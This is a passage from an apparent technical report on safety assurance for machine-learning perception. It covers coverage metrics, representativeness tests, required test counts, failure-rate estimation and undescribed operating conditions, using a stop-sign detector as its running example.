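They applied it to recorded driving in Boston and Singapore. Their nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or driving on a roundabout, can occur together, so they treat each set of patterns found in a scene as its own type. This removes the overlaps, as combining values does in the stop-sign table. They set $n$ to the average number of scenes per type. This is convenient for comparing types, but it makes the standard depend on the data. Duplicating every recording, for example, would double $n$ and leave every coverage value unchanged.

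The method also counts scenes that match no pattern. There were 1,618 in Boston (about 2% of scenes) and 5,457 in Singapore (about 3%), and one example appears to be a car park. A coverage ratio cannot reveal such scenes because it counts only the classes on the list. Developers should therefore report, alongside the ratio, the share of recorded inputs that fit no class.

To find out whether coverage predicts performance, Braat and colleagues trained a path-planning model for cars on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. They combined coverage with an estimate of each scene's complexity into a competence score. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. They note that a model may still act correctly in an unfamiliar scene, such as by waiting behind a stationary vehicle,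 and that their patterns may leave out something important. They do not report the correlation for coverage alone. Still, the weak correlations are a reason not to assume that a model works in a class because the class is well covered.

### Hulls, spheres and densities

For continuous parameters, developers can measure coverage without dividing the domain into bins. Stefani and colleagues review a study in which Hirschle and colleagues evaluated three such approaches. One uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points. Another draws a sphere of fixed radius around each point and measures the space inside the spheres. The third, kernel density estimation, estimates how densely the data fill each part of the domain.

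The differences are easy to see in a domain with two parameters, rain and fog, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose developers have four images, one at each corner of the square formed by the two scales.

| Measure | Coverage from four images |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 100% |
| Circles with radius 0.5 | 314%, or 79% if only the area inside the square counts |
| Circles with radius 0.25 | 79%, or 20% if only the area inside the square counts |
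| Grid of 4 × 4 bins | 25% |

The hull gives a perfect score even though no image has moderate rain or fog, and adding a thousand more images inside it would not change the score. The convex hull that Christensen and colleagues tried on aircraft data had the same weakness. Hulls also become hard to compute as the number of dimensions grows. The score for circles depends mainly on the radius, and nothing about rain or fog determines how large it should be.

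Kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped function $K_w$ of width $w$ on each data point $x_i$ and averages them:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_w(x - x_i).$$

The estimate is high where data points cluster and low where they are scarce, so developers can search for regions below a chosen level. Stefani and colleagues report that this approach handled many dimensions better and could locate poorly covered regions. Developers still have to choose the width and the level, just as they would have to choose bins.

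All three approaches need a meaningful distance between conditions. Visibility can be compared in metres, but the distance between minor and severe damage to a sign is arbitrary. The results of these approaches also do not correspond to the classes in a robustness requirement. The approaches are most useful within a class, for example to check that the "high fog" images are not all near the lower limit of that class.

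### The ForMuLA subspace check

EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, in April 2023. Its example is a neural network, intended for ground maintenance, that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Most of the project concerns mathematical methods for verifying such a network, but the report also includes a check on the data.

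Stefani and colleagues describe a check that divides the component's domain into subspaces, as finely as required, and verifies that each contains enough examples. This is stricter than requiring one data point per class, provided that someone defines "enough". To fill the subspaces, the report uses planned experiments and Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads samples evenly over the range of each parameter. For example, with two parameters divided into four intervals each, four Latin hypercube samples cover all eight intervals but only four of the 16 combinations.

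The demonstration crosses only two factors, mission pattern and operating environment, and the researchers judge the distribution by eye. Stefani and colleagues object that the report does not specify how fine the division should be and that sampling does not guarantee completeness. Judging by eye may be adequate for a small grid like this one, but nobody could do it for the 76,416 combinations of VerticalCAS. The coverage ratio makes the same assessment by calculation.

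### Why completeness and representativeness need separate tests

If a data set has one image for each combination in the stop-sign table, its coverage ratio is 1, but a quarter of its images show heavy rain. Conversely, a data set might show heavy rain in a tenth of its images and dense fog in a tenth, as expected, but have no image that shows both.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate test for representativeness. For each parameter, developers define the distribution they expect in operation. They base it on real-world data if possible, and otherwise on simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order of preference. They then record the source of the distribution and compare the dataset with it.

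The ForMuLA researchers had compared the durations of different phases of flight with expected distributions by means of goodness-of-fit tests, mainly the chi-squared test. If $p_i$ is the expected share of data in bin $i$, $q_i$ the observed share and $n$ the number of data points, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = n\sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

The factor $n$ makes this test unsuitable for very large data sets. Suppose the data should be split equally between two bins, and the observed shares are 50.1% and 49.9%. With 10,000 data points, the statistic is 0.04, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million, it is 7.9, so the data fail the test because of a difference of no practical importance. In the August study, a parameter failed the test even though it followed its expected distribution almost perfectly.

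Stefani and colleagues therefore use two other measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's $V$:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}.$$

Both equal 0 if the data match the expected distribution. The researchers call a divergence $D$ below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.50 or more a failure. For $V$, the corresponding limits are 0.10 and 0.40. The researchers, not EASA, proposed these limits. Because $D$ would be infinite if an expected bin were empty, they give empty bins a share of one in a million. With that share, one empty bin that should contain 6% of the data raises $D$ to about 0.60. With a share of one in a billion, $D$ would be about 1.0.

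Tests of the method used simulated data for the vertical system and a related system that gives horizontal advice. The table lists six of the eight parameters.

| Parameter | Expected distribution | Bins filled | Divergence $D$ | Reported $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
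| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| Bearing of other aircraft | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |

The researchers use altitude as their main example. The data reach almost 90% of the bins but are mostly within 500 feet of zero, whereas the expected distribution extends to 2,800 feet in both directions. The empty bins also raise the divergence, so bearing shows the effect of the proportion of data in each bin more clearly. Its data reach nearly every bin, and the empty ones can account for less than 0.1 of its divergence of 1.12, so almost all of the mismatch must come from the proportions.

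The reported values of $V$ call for caution. When two distributions are close, $D$ is approximately $V^2/2$, so a divergence of 0.0236 for distance should correspond to a $V$ of about 0.22. The paper reports 0.0212, about a tenth of that, possibly because of an extra division by the square root of the number of bins minus one. The printed formula doesn't include this division, but the discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. Without the extra division, $V$ for altitude would be about 1.7, which is a clear failure rather than the reported "good". The apparent disagreement between the two measures may therefore be mostly due to scaling.

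The verdicts also depend on the expected distributions, which the researchers chose by expert judgement for this demonstration. They acknowledge that real encounters probably cluster at small altitude differences, so the broad distribution they assumed may be at fault as much as the data.

In the researchers' full procedure, a parameter passes only if all its bins contain data and both measures are within their limits. Developers then use the coverage ratio to check combinations of parameters. The researchers put this check last because correcting the proportions adds data and changes the mix of combinations. However, adding data cannot empty a combination that is already covered, but filling rare combinations changes the proportions. Developers should therefore retest representativeness after filling the gaps.

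### Filling empty classes with synthetic data

Once developers know which classes are empty, they can fill them with real or synthetic data. When Paterson and colleagues found too few images with heavy rain, they added synthetic ones. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose a method that starts from the requirements and uses synthetic images to close gaps in data for automated vehicles. They argue that collecting enough real data takes a long time, depends on chance and can be dangerous.

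Realistic data is harder to produce for some model inputs than for others. VerticalCAS receives a few numbers, so a simulation is realistic if the simulated aircraft move as real ones do. A camera image contains millions of values, and heavy rain changes many of them in ways that are hard to imitate. It darkens the sky, puts reflections on the road and leaves drops on the lens. An image of a sunny street with white streaks drawn over it counts as "high rain" in the table but does not look like heavy rain.

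Developers need to show that each synthetic image belongs to the class it is meant to fill. If "high rain" means more than a stated number of millimetres per hour, the generator should reproduce the visibility and contrast that a camera records in rain that heavy. Each image's label also has to remain correct. A generative model that adds rain may blur the word on a stop sign or alter the sign's shape, so that the image no longer matches its label. People can check a sample of the images for such errors.

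They also need to show that the detector responds to synthetic images as it does to real ones, which they can test only in a class that has both. Suppose the detector finds 94% of signs in real moderate rain and 97% in synthetic moderate rain. The synthetic images are about three percentage points easier, so finding 96% of signs in synthetic heavy rain is poor evidence that the detector would find 95% in real heavy rain.

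Similar recall does not prove that the images are similar. For example, the monitor that Keser and colleagues tested reacted very differently to artificial and real rain. If developers use the same generator for training and verification images, the detector may also learn to recognise signs through that generator's version of rain. Using a different generator for the verification images reduces this risk, and using a few real images from the class is better still.

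Synthetic images can be less varied than their number suggests. If developers add rain to ten photographs in 100 different ways, they have 1,000 images but only ten scenes. The coverage ratio does not distinguish these images from images of 1,000 separate scenes, or from real photographs. Developers should therefore report real and synthetic coverage separately, for example as 1,500 combinations with real images, 200 with synthetic images only, and 28 with none.

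## How much test evidence does each class need?

To claim with 95% confidence that the stop-sign detector misses at most 5% of the signs in a class, developers need 59 independent tests from that class with no misses. One data point is enough to cover a class, but it supports almost no claim about performance. If the detector finds the only test sign in a class, developers can be 95% confident only that it misses at most 95% of such signs.

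### Tests without a failure

If a detector fails on a share $p$ of the inputs in a class, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Let $a$ be the largest acceptable chance that a detector passes when its failure rate is just above the limit $p$. Setting $(1-p)^n = a$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln a}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ = 5% and $a$ = 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, $n$ is 58.4, so the developers need 59 tests.

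| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests per class | Tests for 1,728 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24,192 |
| 5% | 59 | 101,952 |
| 1% | 299 | 516,672 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,175,360 |

For a small limit $p$, the required number of tests $n$ is roughly $3/p$. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use this formula for a detector that finds cars with a laser scanner. They treat the result as a lower bound, because any failure raises the number of tests required.

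Rare classes take the longest to test. If one in 100,000 signs on the road belongs to a class, a car has to pass 5.9 million signs on average to record 59 from that class. At 10,000 signs a year, that takes one car 590 years, or a fleet of 1,000 cars about seven months.

### Claims about many classes at once

If each class is tested separately to 95% confidence, some bad classes will pass by luck. If the failure rate were just above 5% in all 1,728 classes, about 84 of them would pass all 59 tests. For 95% joint confidence in all the claims, developers can use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of claims. With $a$ = 5%/1,728, $n$ rises to 204 tests per class and the total to 352,512. Patel and Jung also call for this division when a safety argument relies on several test results.

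Developers need the correction if they keep the classes that pass and exclude or retest the others, but not if they accept the detector only when every class passes. Any bad class then has at most a 5% chance of passing, so a detector with a bad class has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. However, a detector that must pass all 101,952 tests has an even chance of doing so only if its failure rate is about seven in a million, far below the rate the requirement allows.

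### When some tests fail

A failed test does not have to end the assessment. If developers decide in advance to accept up to $k$ failures, they need enough tests to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le a.$$

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%, a class needs 59 tests if none fail, 93 if one fails, 124 if two fail and 208 if five fail.

The developers have to choose $k$ before testing. Suppose they run 59 tests, see one failure, and then add 34 more to reach 93. A detector with a failure rate of 5% now has two opportunities to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.5%.

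A plan that permits no failures needs only 59 tests per class, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector that finds 97% of signs in a class meets the requirement, yet it has only a 17% chance of passing all 59 tests. To give it an 80% chance while keeping 95% confidence, the developers would need about 630 tests per class, or 1.1 million for the whole table. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes choosing the number of tests to limit the chances of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one.

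None of these formulas applies directly to the mean average precision in MLR1, because they require tests that each pass or fail. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks all its detections in the test set, so a single image has no result of its own, and one confident false detection can lower the precision calculated for signs in other images. Developers can instead estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing recordings at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating average precision each time. This works poorly in small classes. If a class has ten signs and the detector finds them all with no false detections, every draw gives a score of 1, so the uncertainty appears to be zero. The separate limits on missed signs and false detections suggested for MLR2 are easier to test.

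### Frames from one video

Frames recorded during one approach to a sign are not independent tests. They all show the same sign in the same weather, and a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. A car can record 120 frames of one sign as it approaches from 80 metres, so counting each frame as a test would supply the required 59 in half an approach.

A common approximation for the number of independent tests in $m$ frames is

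$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in two frames of the same approach. With $\rho$ = 0.1, the 120 frames are worth about nine independent tests, and with $\rho$ = 0.5 they are worth about two. The developers would then need some 30 approaches, or 3,600 frames, to match 59 independent tests. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures. The cautious choice is to count each approach once and record 59 different signs.

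The result of an approach is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, such as 10%. For results like this, Patel and Jung use the Hoeffding–Bentkus test, which is valid for independent results anywhere between 0 and 1. If every result is 0, it requires the same number of tests as the formula for failure-free tests.

Their study shows how much the choice of independent unit matters. They tested whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still kept the average share of false detections below a limit in another, such as rain. Counting frames as independent gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons, but counting whole recordings gave one in only five.

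In one division of the rain data, 414 frames were available for testing. If these were independent and free of false detections, they would support an upper limit of 0.7% on the false-detection rate, with 95% confidence. When Patel and Jung divided the data by recording, each test set had 9 to 12 rain recordings. Even 12 recordings without false detections would support a limit no lower than 22%. Recordings may not be fully independent either, since some come from the same car on the same day.

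Another solution is to define the test so that each event counts once. Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 applies to a whole taxi operation rather than to each image. Demonstrating this limit directly would take about 15,000 failure-free operations. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) counts only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, and leaves later frames to a separate claim about tracking. For a stop sign, this frame would often be the hardest, at about 80 metres. Counting only this frame removes the dependence between frames from the same approach, but two cars that pass the same sign on the same foggy morning still don't provide independent tests.

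The formulas also assume that the failure rate stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that software updates and changing environments can violate this assumption. If developers retrain the detector after 40 successful tests, they have to start the count again because those tests describe the old model.

### From classes to an overall failure rate

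Once developers have a failure rate for each class, they can calculate the overall rate with the law of total probability. If $e_k$ is the exposure of class $k$ and $f_k$ is the failure rate in it, the overall rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_k e_k f_k.$$

This holds if the classes cover all operating conditions. Otherwise, the sum needs an extra term for the conditions that no class describes. *CUBICS* (2026) uses the same principle, weighting Bayesian estimates for each operating situation by the situation's expected frequency.

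Exposures are often as uncertain as failure rates. The table lists known failure rates for an invented detector and three sets of exposures that might all be consistent with the weather records.

| Class | Failure rate | Exposure in mild years | Best estimate | Exposure in bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| Rain | 4% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Fog | 30% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
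| Overall failure rate | | 1.44% | 1.82% | 2.52% |

If the limit is 2%, the detector passes with the best estimate and fails in bad years, even though its performance in each class does not change.

Dong and colleagues combine both kinds of uncertainty. If the estimates of $e_k$ and $f_k$ are independent, the variance of their product is

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_k f_k) = f_k^2\operatorname{Var}(e_k) + e_k^2\operatorname{Var}(f_k) + \operatorname{Var}(e_k)\operatorname{Var}(f_k),$$

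where $e_k$ and $f_k$ on the right-hand side are the best estimates. Suppose the exposure to fog has a standard deviation of one percentage point and the failure rate in fog has one of five points. The exposure then causes 88% of the variance in fog's contribution. Further tests in fog would barely improve the estimate of the overall rate, so the developers should spend their money on better weather records.

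Exposures matter much less if every class has to meet the same limit, because, as Patel and Jung point out, the overall rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst class. The conditions within each class must still occur in the same proportions as in the tests.

### Dividing the input space into small cells

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the total-probability formula to regions much smaller than data classes to estimate the probability that a model mislabels the next random input. Dong and colleagues extended the method to robots and built safety arguments around it.

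The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label. To choose the size, the researchers measure the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different labels.
2. Estimate the exposure of each cell with kernel density estimation.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell and measure the share that the model mislabels.
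4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its exposure and add up the results.

Their main example is a set of points in a square, each with one of several labels. Points with different labels are at least about 0.004 apart, so the researchers divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. If all the recorded points in a cell have the same label, the cell gets that label. If they have different labels, the researchers set the cell's failure rate to 100% as a precaution. An empty cell gets the label the model itself predicts most often for random inputs in it.

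Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on two other sets of points and two standard image collections.

| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells | Average weighted by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
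| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, failures cluster near the boundary between labels, where inputs are also common, so weighting by exposure raises the estimate. For the digits, weighting lowers the estimate by two thirds because the common cells are easier than the rare ones.

The low estimates for the points need more explanation than the papers give. In the main example, the stated 97.5% upper confidence bound is 0.49%, about a quarter of the error on the test data. If the test data represent operation, both figures estimate the same failure rate and should be close, yet Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the model is robust. One possible reason for the gap is that the model's own vote determines the label of an empty cell, so if the model is consistently wrong there, the method counts its errors as correct. The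 printed bound also fits the stated formula only if the column labelled as variances contains standard deviations. If the values are variances, the bound should be 0.88%.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the researchers adapt the method to images. For the digits, Zhao and colleagues report 3.65%, while Dong and colleagues report 0.047% for a model with the same training and test errors. The two papers use different cell sizes and choose cells differently. A developer with a limit of 1% would accept the model only on Dong and colleagues' estimate.

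Some of the method's assumptions would be hard to defend for a stop-sign detector.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The recorded data represent operation | Developers have added extra images of rare conditions |
| All inputs in a cell share one true label | In dense fog, images of different signs can be almost identical |
| The model does better than random guessing in every cell | The model is consistently wrong in conditions missing from its training data |
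| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Raindrops and sensor noise follow patterns |
| The estimates of exposure and failure rate are independent | Where data are scarce, both estimates may be wrong |
| For images, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty | The exposure estimates are themselves far off |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent operation and that independence is hard to justify. They doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning is as rigorous with weaker assumptions.

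The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, so nobody can test them all for camera images. In the first version, the researchers compress the images to 8 or 16 dimensions, rank the cells by exposure, and test only the most common ones. They suggest stopping once these account for, say, 99% of operation and assuming a failure rate of up to 100% in the rest. With that cautious assumption, the estimate can't fall below 1%, however good the model is. In the later version, they test a random sample of cells and calculate a weighted average.

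Dong and colleagues applied the later version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, and to a small ground robot that recognises five signs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training. Adversarial training cut the estimated failure rate on the small photographs from 31.5% to 9.7%, but it also reduced the ground robot's mean average precision on the test images from 98.8% to 80.1%. The researchers warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make a model less reliable overall.

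The cells do not reduce the number of separate scenes that a data class needs. Small variations of a photograph show how the model behaves on images close to it, but they add no new scenes, and neither does synthetic rain.

### Testing less

Developers can reduce the number of tests by pooling classes that they expect to behave alike. If they pool ten classes and run six tests in each without a failure, they can claim that the average failure rate over the ten is at most 5%, with one tenth of the usual effort. To make the same claim about each class, they have to assume that all ten have the same failure rate. If one class has a failure rate of 20% and the others have none, the pool has a 26% chance of passing. The claim about the pool is then correct, because the true average is 2%, but the detector misses one sign in five in the bad class.

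Testing pairs of values is a systematic form of pooling. The table has 16 combinations of rain and fog, so running 59 tests for each pair of values would take at least 944 in total, compared with 101,952 if each class needed 59. The developers would have to assume that failures depend on at most two conditions at a time, which may not be true for image recognition.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between estimating each class's failure rate separately and pooling all the results. It treats the rates as different but related, so each class's estimate also draws on results from the others. Suppose the estimated failure rate based on the other classes is about 3%, and the model gives this as much weight as 50 tests. If the detector fails three of ten tests in a new class, the estimate for that class is (1.5 + 3)/60 = 7.5%, not 30%. The lower estimate is sensible if the class resembles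 the others and the three failures were bad luck, but it obscures evidence of a real problem if the class is unusually dangerous. The model even gives an estimate of 3% for a class that nobody has tested. Developers should therefore report the raw counts alongside the estimates.

Developers can also use exposure to decide where to test. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that testers may waste their budget on failures that rarely or never occur in operation. To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, statisticians make the number of tests in each class proportional to $e_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$, where $e_k$ is the class's exposure and $f_k$ is its failure rate. For the invented detector, 1,000 tests would be split into about 783 in clear conditions, 137 in rain and 80 in fog. This method requires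 rough estimates of the failure rates before testing. It is also unsuitable for a requirement on each class, because a class with almost no exposure would get almost no tests.

The number of tests for each class should depend on the harm a failure there can do. If slower driving in dense fog justifies a limit of 20% on missed signs, each of the 432 combinations with dense fog needs 14 tests instead of 59, which saves 19,440 tests. This saving depends on the estimate that only a quarter of misses in fog lead to a collision, so that estimate needs evidence too.

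Evidence from before the test can also count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the least favourable complete set of beliefs consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before testing, that the detector misses at most 3% of signs in a class. By their formula, 36 failure-free tests are then enough for 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%. The assessor needs to justify the 90% separately for each class, because good results in clear weather are weak evidence of performance in dense fog.

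A single failure can undo this saving. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned movements and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. If the assessor assumes only a minimum for the total failure rate, the least favourable belief is that a good monitor never makes one of these errors. If the monitor then makes that error, the assessor's confidence falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the assessor instead assumes a tiny minimum rate for each error, a finite number of successes is enough to restore confidence. That number depends on the assumed minimum, which in their example is one in a thousand trillion, far too small to measure.

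## How do gaps in the partition weaken the assurance claim?

A gap in the partition leaves some operating conditions without adequate evidence, so the safety case supports a weaker claim than it appears to. Developers who know about a gap and disclose it can limit the claim to the conditions they have tested, but developers who do not know about it may claim that the detector works in conditions where it fails.

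### Five kinds of gap

| Gap | Example for the stop-sign detector | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dimension | The table leaves out snow | The argument appears to cover all weather but has no evidence about snow |
| Missing value | Obscuration stops at 50% | A sign that is 70% hidden has no class and no requirement |
| Too little evidence | An in-scope class has ten test images | The claim about this class lacks support |
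| Hidden subgroup | The detector misses all temporary signs in a class that it passes | The class average is correct but does not hold throughout the class |
| Wrong assignment | Annotators record moderate fog as dense fog | Results from easy images support a claim about a harder class |

Developers can find a missing value or an under-tested class by inspecting the table and counting images. They can then narrow the claim, for example to signs that are at most half hidden. The narrower claim may well be true, but developers must justify each exclusion separately, and the car may still encounter the excluded conditions.

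A missing dimension is harder to find than a missing value because the table contains no sign of it. If some test images show snow, they form a hidden subgroup within the other classes. If none do, nobody knows how the detector performs in snow, so a claim about all weather is unsupported even if it is true. Once someone notices the omission, developers can exclude snow and narrow the claim, as they would for a missing value.

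A class average can hide failures in a subgroup, just as an average over all conditions can. If temporary signs at roadworks make up 4% of a class, a detector can miss all of them and still meet a 95% requirement for the class. If developers then apply the class average to every part of the class, their assurance claim is false.

Assigning test data to the wrong class can make even the class average wrong. Suppose a detector finds 99% of signs in moderate fog and 93% in dense fog. If 40% of the test images in the dense-fog class really show moderate fog, its measured recall is 95.4%, and it wrongly passes any test with a threshold between 93% and 95.4%. The developers could correct the claim by auditing the records. If they assume that the detector found the sign in every misplaced image, its recall on the rest is (95.4 − 40)/60 = 92.3%.

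Schnitzer and colleagues propose controlling labelling errors with written guidelines, a knowledge test for annotators, human review of a fixed share of the labels, and software that searches for inconsistent labels. They worry most about systematic errors, because networks can often learn well despite random ones. Their labels mark railway track in images, but the same checks would work for weather records. In a test set, errors in one direction do the most harm, because annotators who consistently overestimate fog, for example, will put easier images in the hardest classes.

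### A failure bound with an undescribed share

The total-probability formula gives the overall failure rate only if the classes cover every input. If they do not, developers can add a term for the undescribed inputs and assume that the detector fails on all of them:

$$\lambda \le e_s f_s + c + u.$$

Here $e_s$ is the share of inputs in scope, $f_s$ is the failure rate on them, $c$ is the contribution from excluded conditions that the monitor misses, and $u$ is the undescribed share. Suppose 97.5% of inputs are in scope, 0.5% are in excluded classes, and 2% are undescribed. The 2% figure is plausible, since Braat and colleagues found that 2% to 3% of recorded driving scenes matched none of their patterns.

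| Case | In scope | Missed exclusions | Undescribed | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% failure rate in scope | 0.975% | 0.05% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Failure rate in scope cut to 0.5% | 0.49% | 0.05% | 2% | 2.5% |
| No failures in scope | 0% | 0.05% | 2% | 2.05% |
| Half the undescribed inputs moved into scope, with a 1% failure rate | 0.985% | 0.05% | 1% | 2.0% |

If the limit is 2%, no amount of testing in the known classes would be enough. Showing a failure rate of 0.5% instead of 1% would take twice as many failure-free tests and lower the bound by only half a percentage point. Describing half of the missing conditions and showing that the detector works in them would lower the bound by one percentage point.

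Assuming that the detector always fails on undescribed inputs is cautious, since it may handle most of them. But developers would need tests in those conditions to justify a lower failure rate, and they can't plan tests for conditions that nobody has listed. They can start by testing the detector on recorded inputs that match no class. If it works on most of these, they have some evidence for a lower failure rate, at least in the conditions they happened to record.

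It is easy to leave the term $u$ out of a safety claim without stating anything false. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines an acceptably safe system by a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{output meets its guarantees} \mid \text{input meets the assumptions}) \ge AC,$$

where $AC$ is the acceptance criterion. Inputs that violate the assumptions do not count. If the assumptions consist of the in-scope classes, the invented detector has a failure rate of 1% under this definition, although it may fail on 3% of all inputs. Both figures are correct, but someone who takes the 1% to cover all driving will underestimate the risk. Burton also warns that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs to a complex system such as a self-driving car. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation.

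### Estimating the undescribed share with Good–Turing

Developers can estimate the undescribed share from the conditions that they have seen exactly once. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, developed it while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If $n$ is the number of independent observations and $f_1$ is the number of conditions that occur only once, the estimate is

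$$\hat{u} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

We can justify this estimate by removing each of the $n$ observations in turn and checking whether its condition still appears among the rest. The condition will be missing only if it occurred once, which is true for $f_1$ of the observations. So about $f_1/n$ of future observations should also have conditions that are not in the sample. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because each check uses a sample that is one observation smaller than the real one.

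Suppose annotators examine 5,000 independently chosen stop signs, assigning each to a class if one fits and otherwise describing its conditions in their own words. They find no class for 150 signs, or 3%. Of these, 50 are in falling snow, and the other 100 are each in a condition that occurs only once, such as a sign reflected in a wet shop window. If the developers add all 101 new conditions to the table, the share that remains undescribed is about 100/5,000 = 2%. The additions reduce the undescribed share by only a third, and almost all of that reduction comes from the snow class. The other 100 new classes have only one image each, so they still lack evidence.

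Applying the formula to the 1,728 existing combinations would instead estimate how much of operation falls in listed classes that have no data yet. Annotators have to be free to write new descriptions, because otherwise they will record a snowy image as clear and $f_1$ will not include it.

The estimate also fails if the observations are not independent. When a car records 120 frames of each sign, every condition appears many times, so $f_1$ and the estimate are both zero. Counting each sign once avoids this. A sample collected in summer is unsuitable for estimating conditions in winter. A data set is also unsuitable if developers have added images of rare conditions to it. Even a good estimate gives only the total probability of unseen conditions. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that results of this kind do not give the probability of any single unseen event.

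The level of detail in the descriptions matters just as much. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They divided data from wearable motion sensors first into 14 activities, then added the sensor's tilt (44 observed states) and the intensity of movement (78). The share of data in poorly supported states rose each time, although the data had not changed. They note that merging states gives only a lower bound on the share that lacks support.

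Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of operation falls in states with fewer than five examples, both for a motion-sensor data set and for 275 hospital admissions. They treat this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning, but the evidence is weak because they divided the motion data more finely for this comparison than in their other tests, and 275 admissions are very few for a detailed list of diagnoses. They also calculated these results from the observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing formula, so states that never appeared contribute nothing to the 95% figure.

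A simpler check is to freeze the table and collect a new random sample. If 299 independently sampled signs all fit a class in the table, developers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of signs fit none. Unlike Good–Turing, this check needs a new sample after each change to the table. Both methods depend on annotators noticing that a condition is new.

### Counting new ways to fail

Developers care about an undescribed condition mainly if the detector fails in it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, therefore estimate the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check this estimate after every test and stop when it is low enough. An ordinary confidence bound is less reliable when used this way, because repeated checking makes developers more likely to stop when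 the bound happens to be too low.

The method works like a series of bets that new failures have become rarer than a limit $u$. Let $X_i$ be 1 if test $i$ reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. After each test, the bettor's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda(u - X_i),$$

where $\lambda$ here is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the probability of a new failure is still at least $u$, the bettor should not expect to gain, so a large gain is evidence that it has fallen below $u$. For 95% confidence, the money has to grow twentyfold. With $u$ = 1% and the largest bet, this takes 302 tests without a new failure, close to the 299 in the usual formula. But one new failure at that setting wipes out 99% of the money. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting times, which makes the method less sensitive to the many new failures early in testing.

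The method was tried on records of AI coding assistants, with failures sorted into 538 categories. In one experiment, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new failure was below 10% per session. The number is high partly because fine categories make more failures count as new. A developer of a stop-sign detector would also have to choose how fine to make the categories. If "missed a sign in bad weather" is one kind of failure, the bound will fall quickly but give the developer little information.

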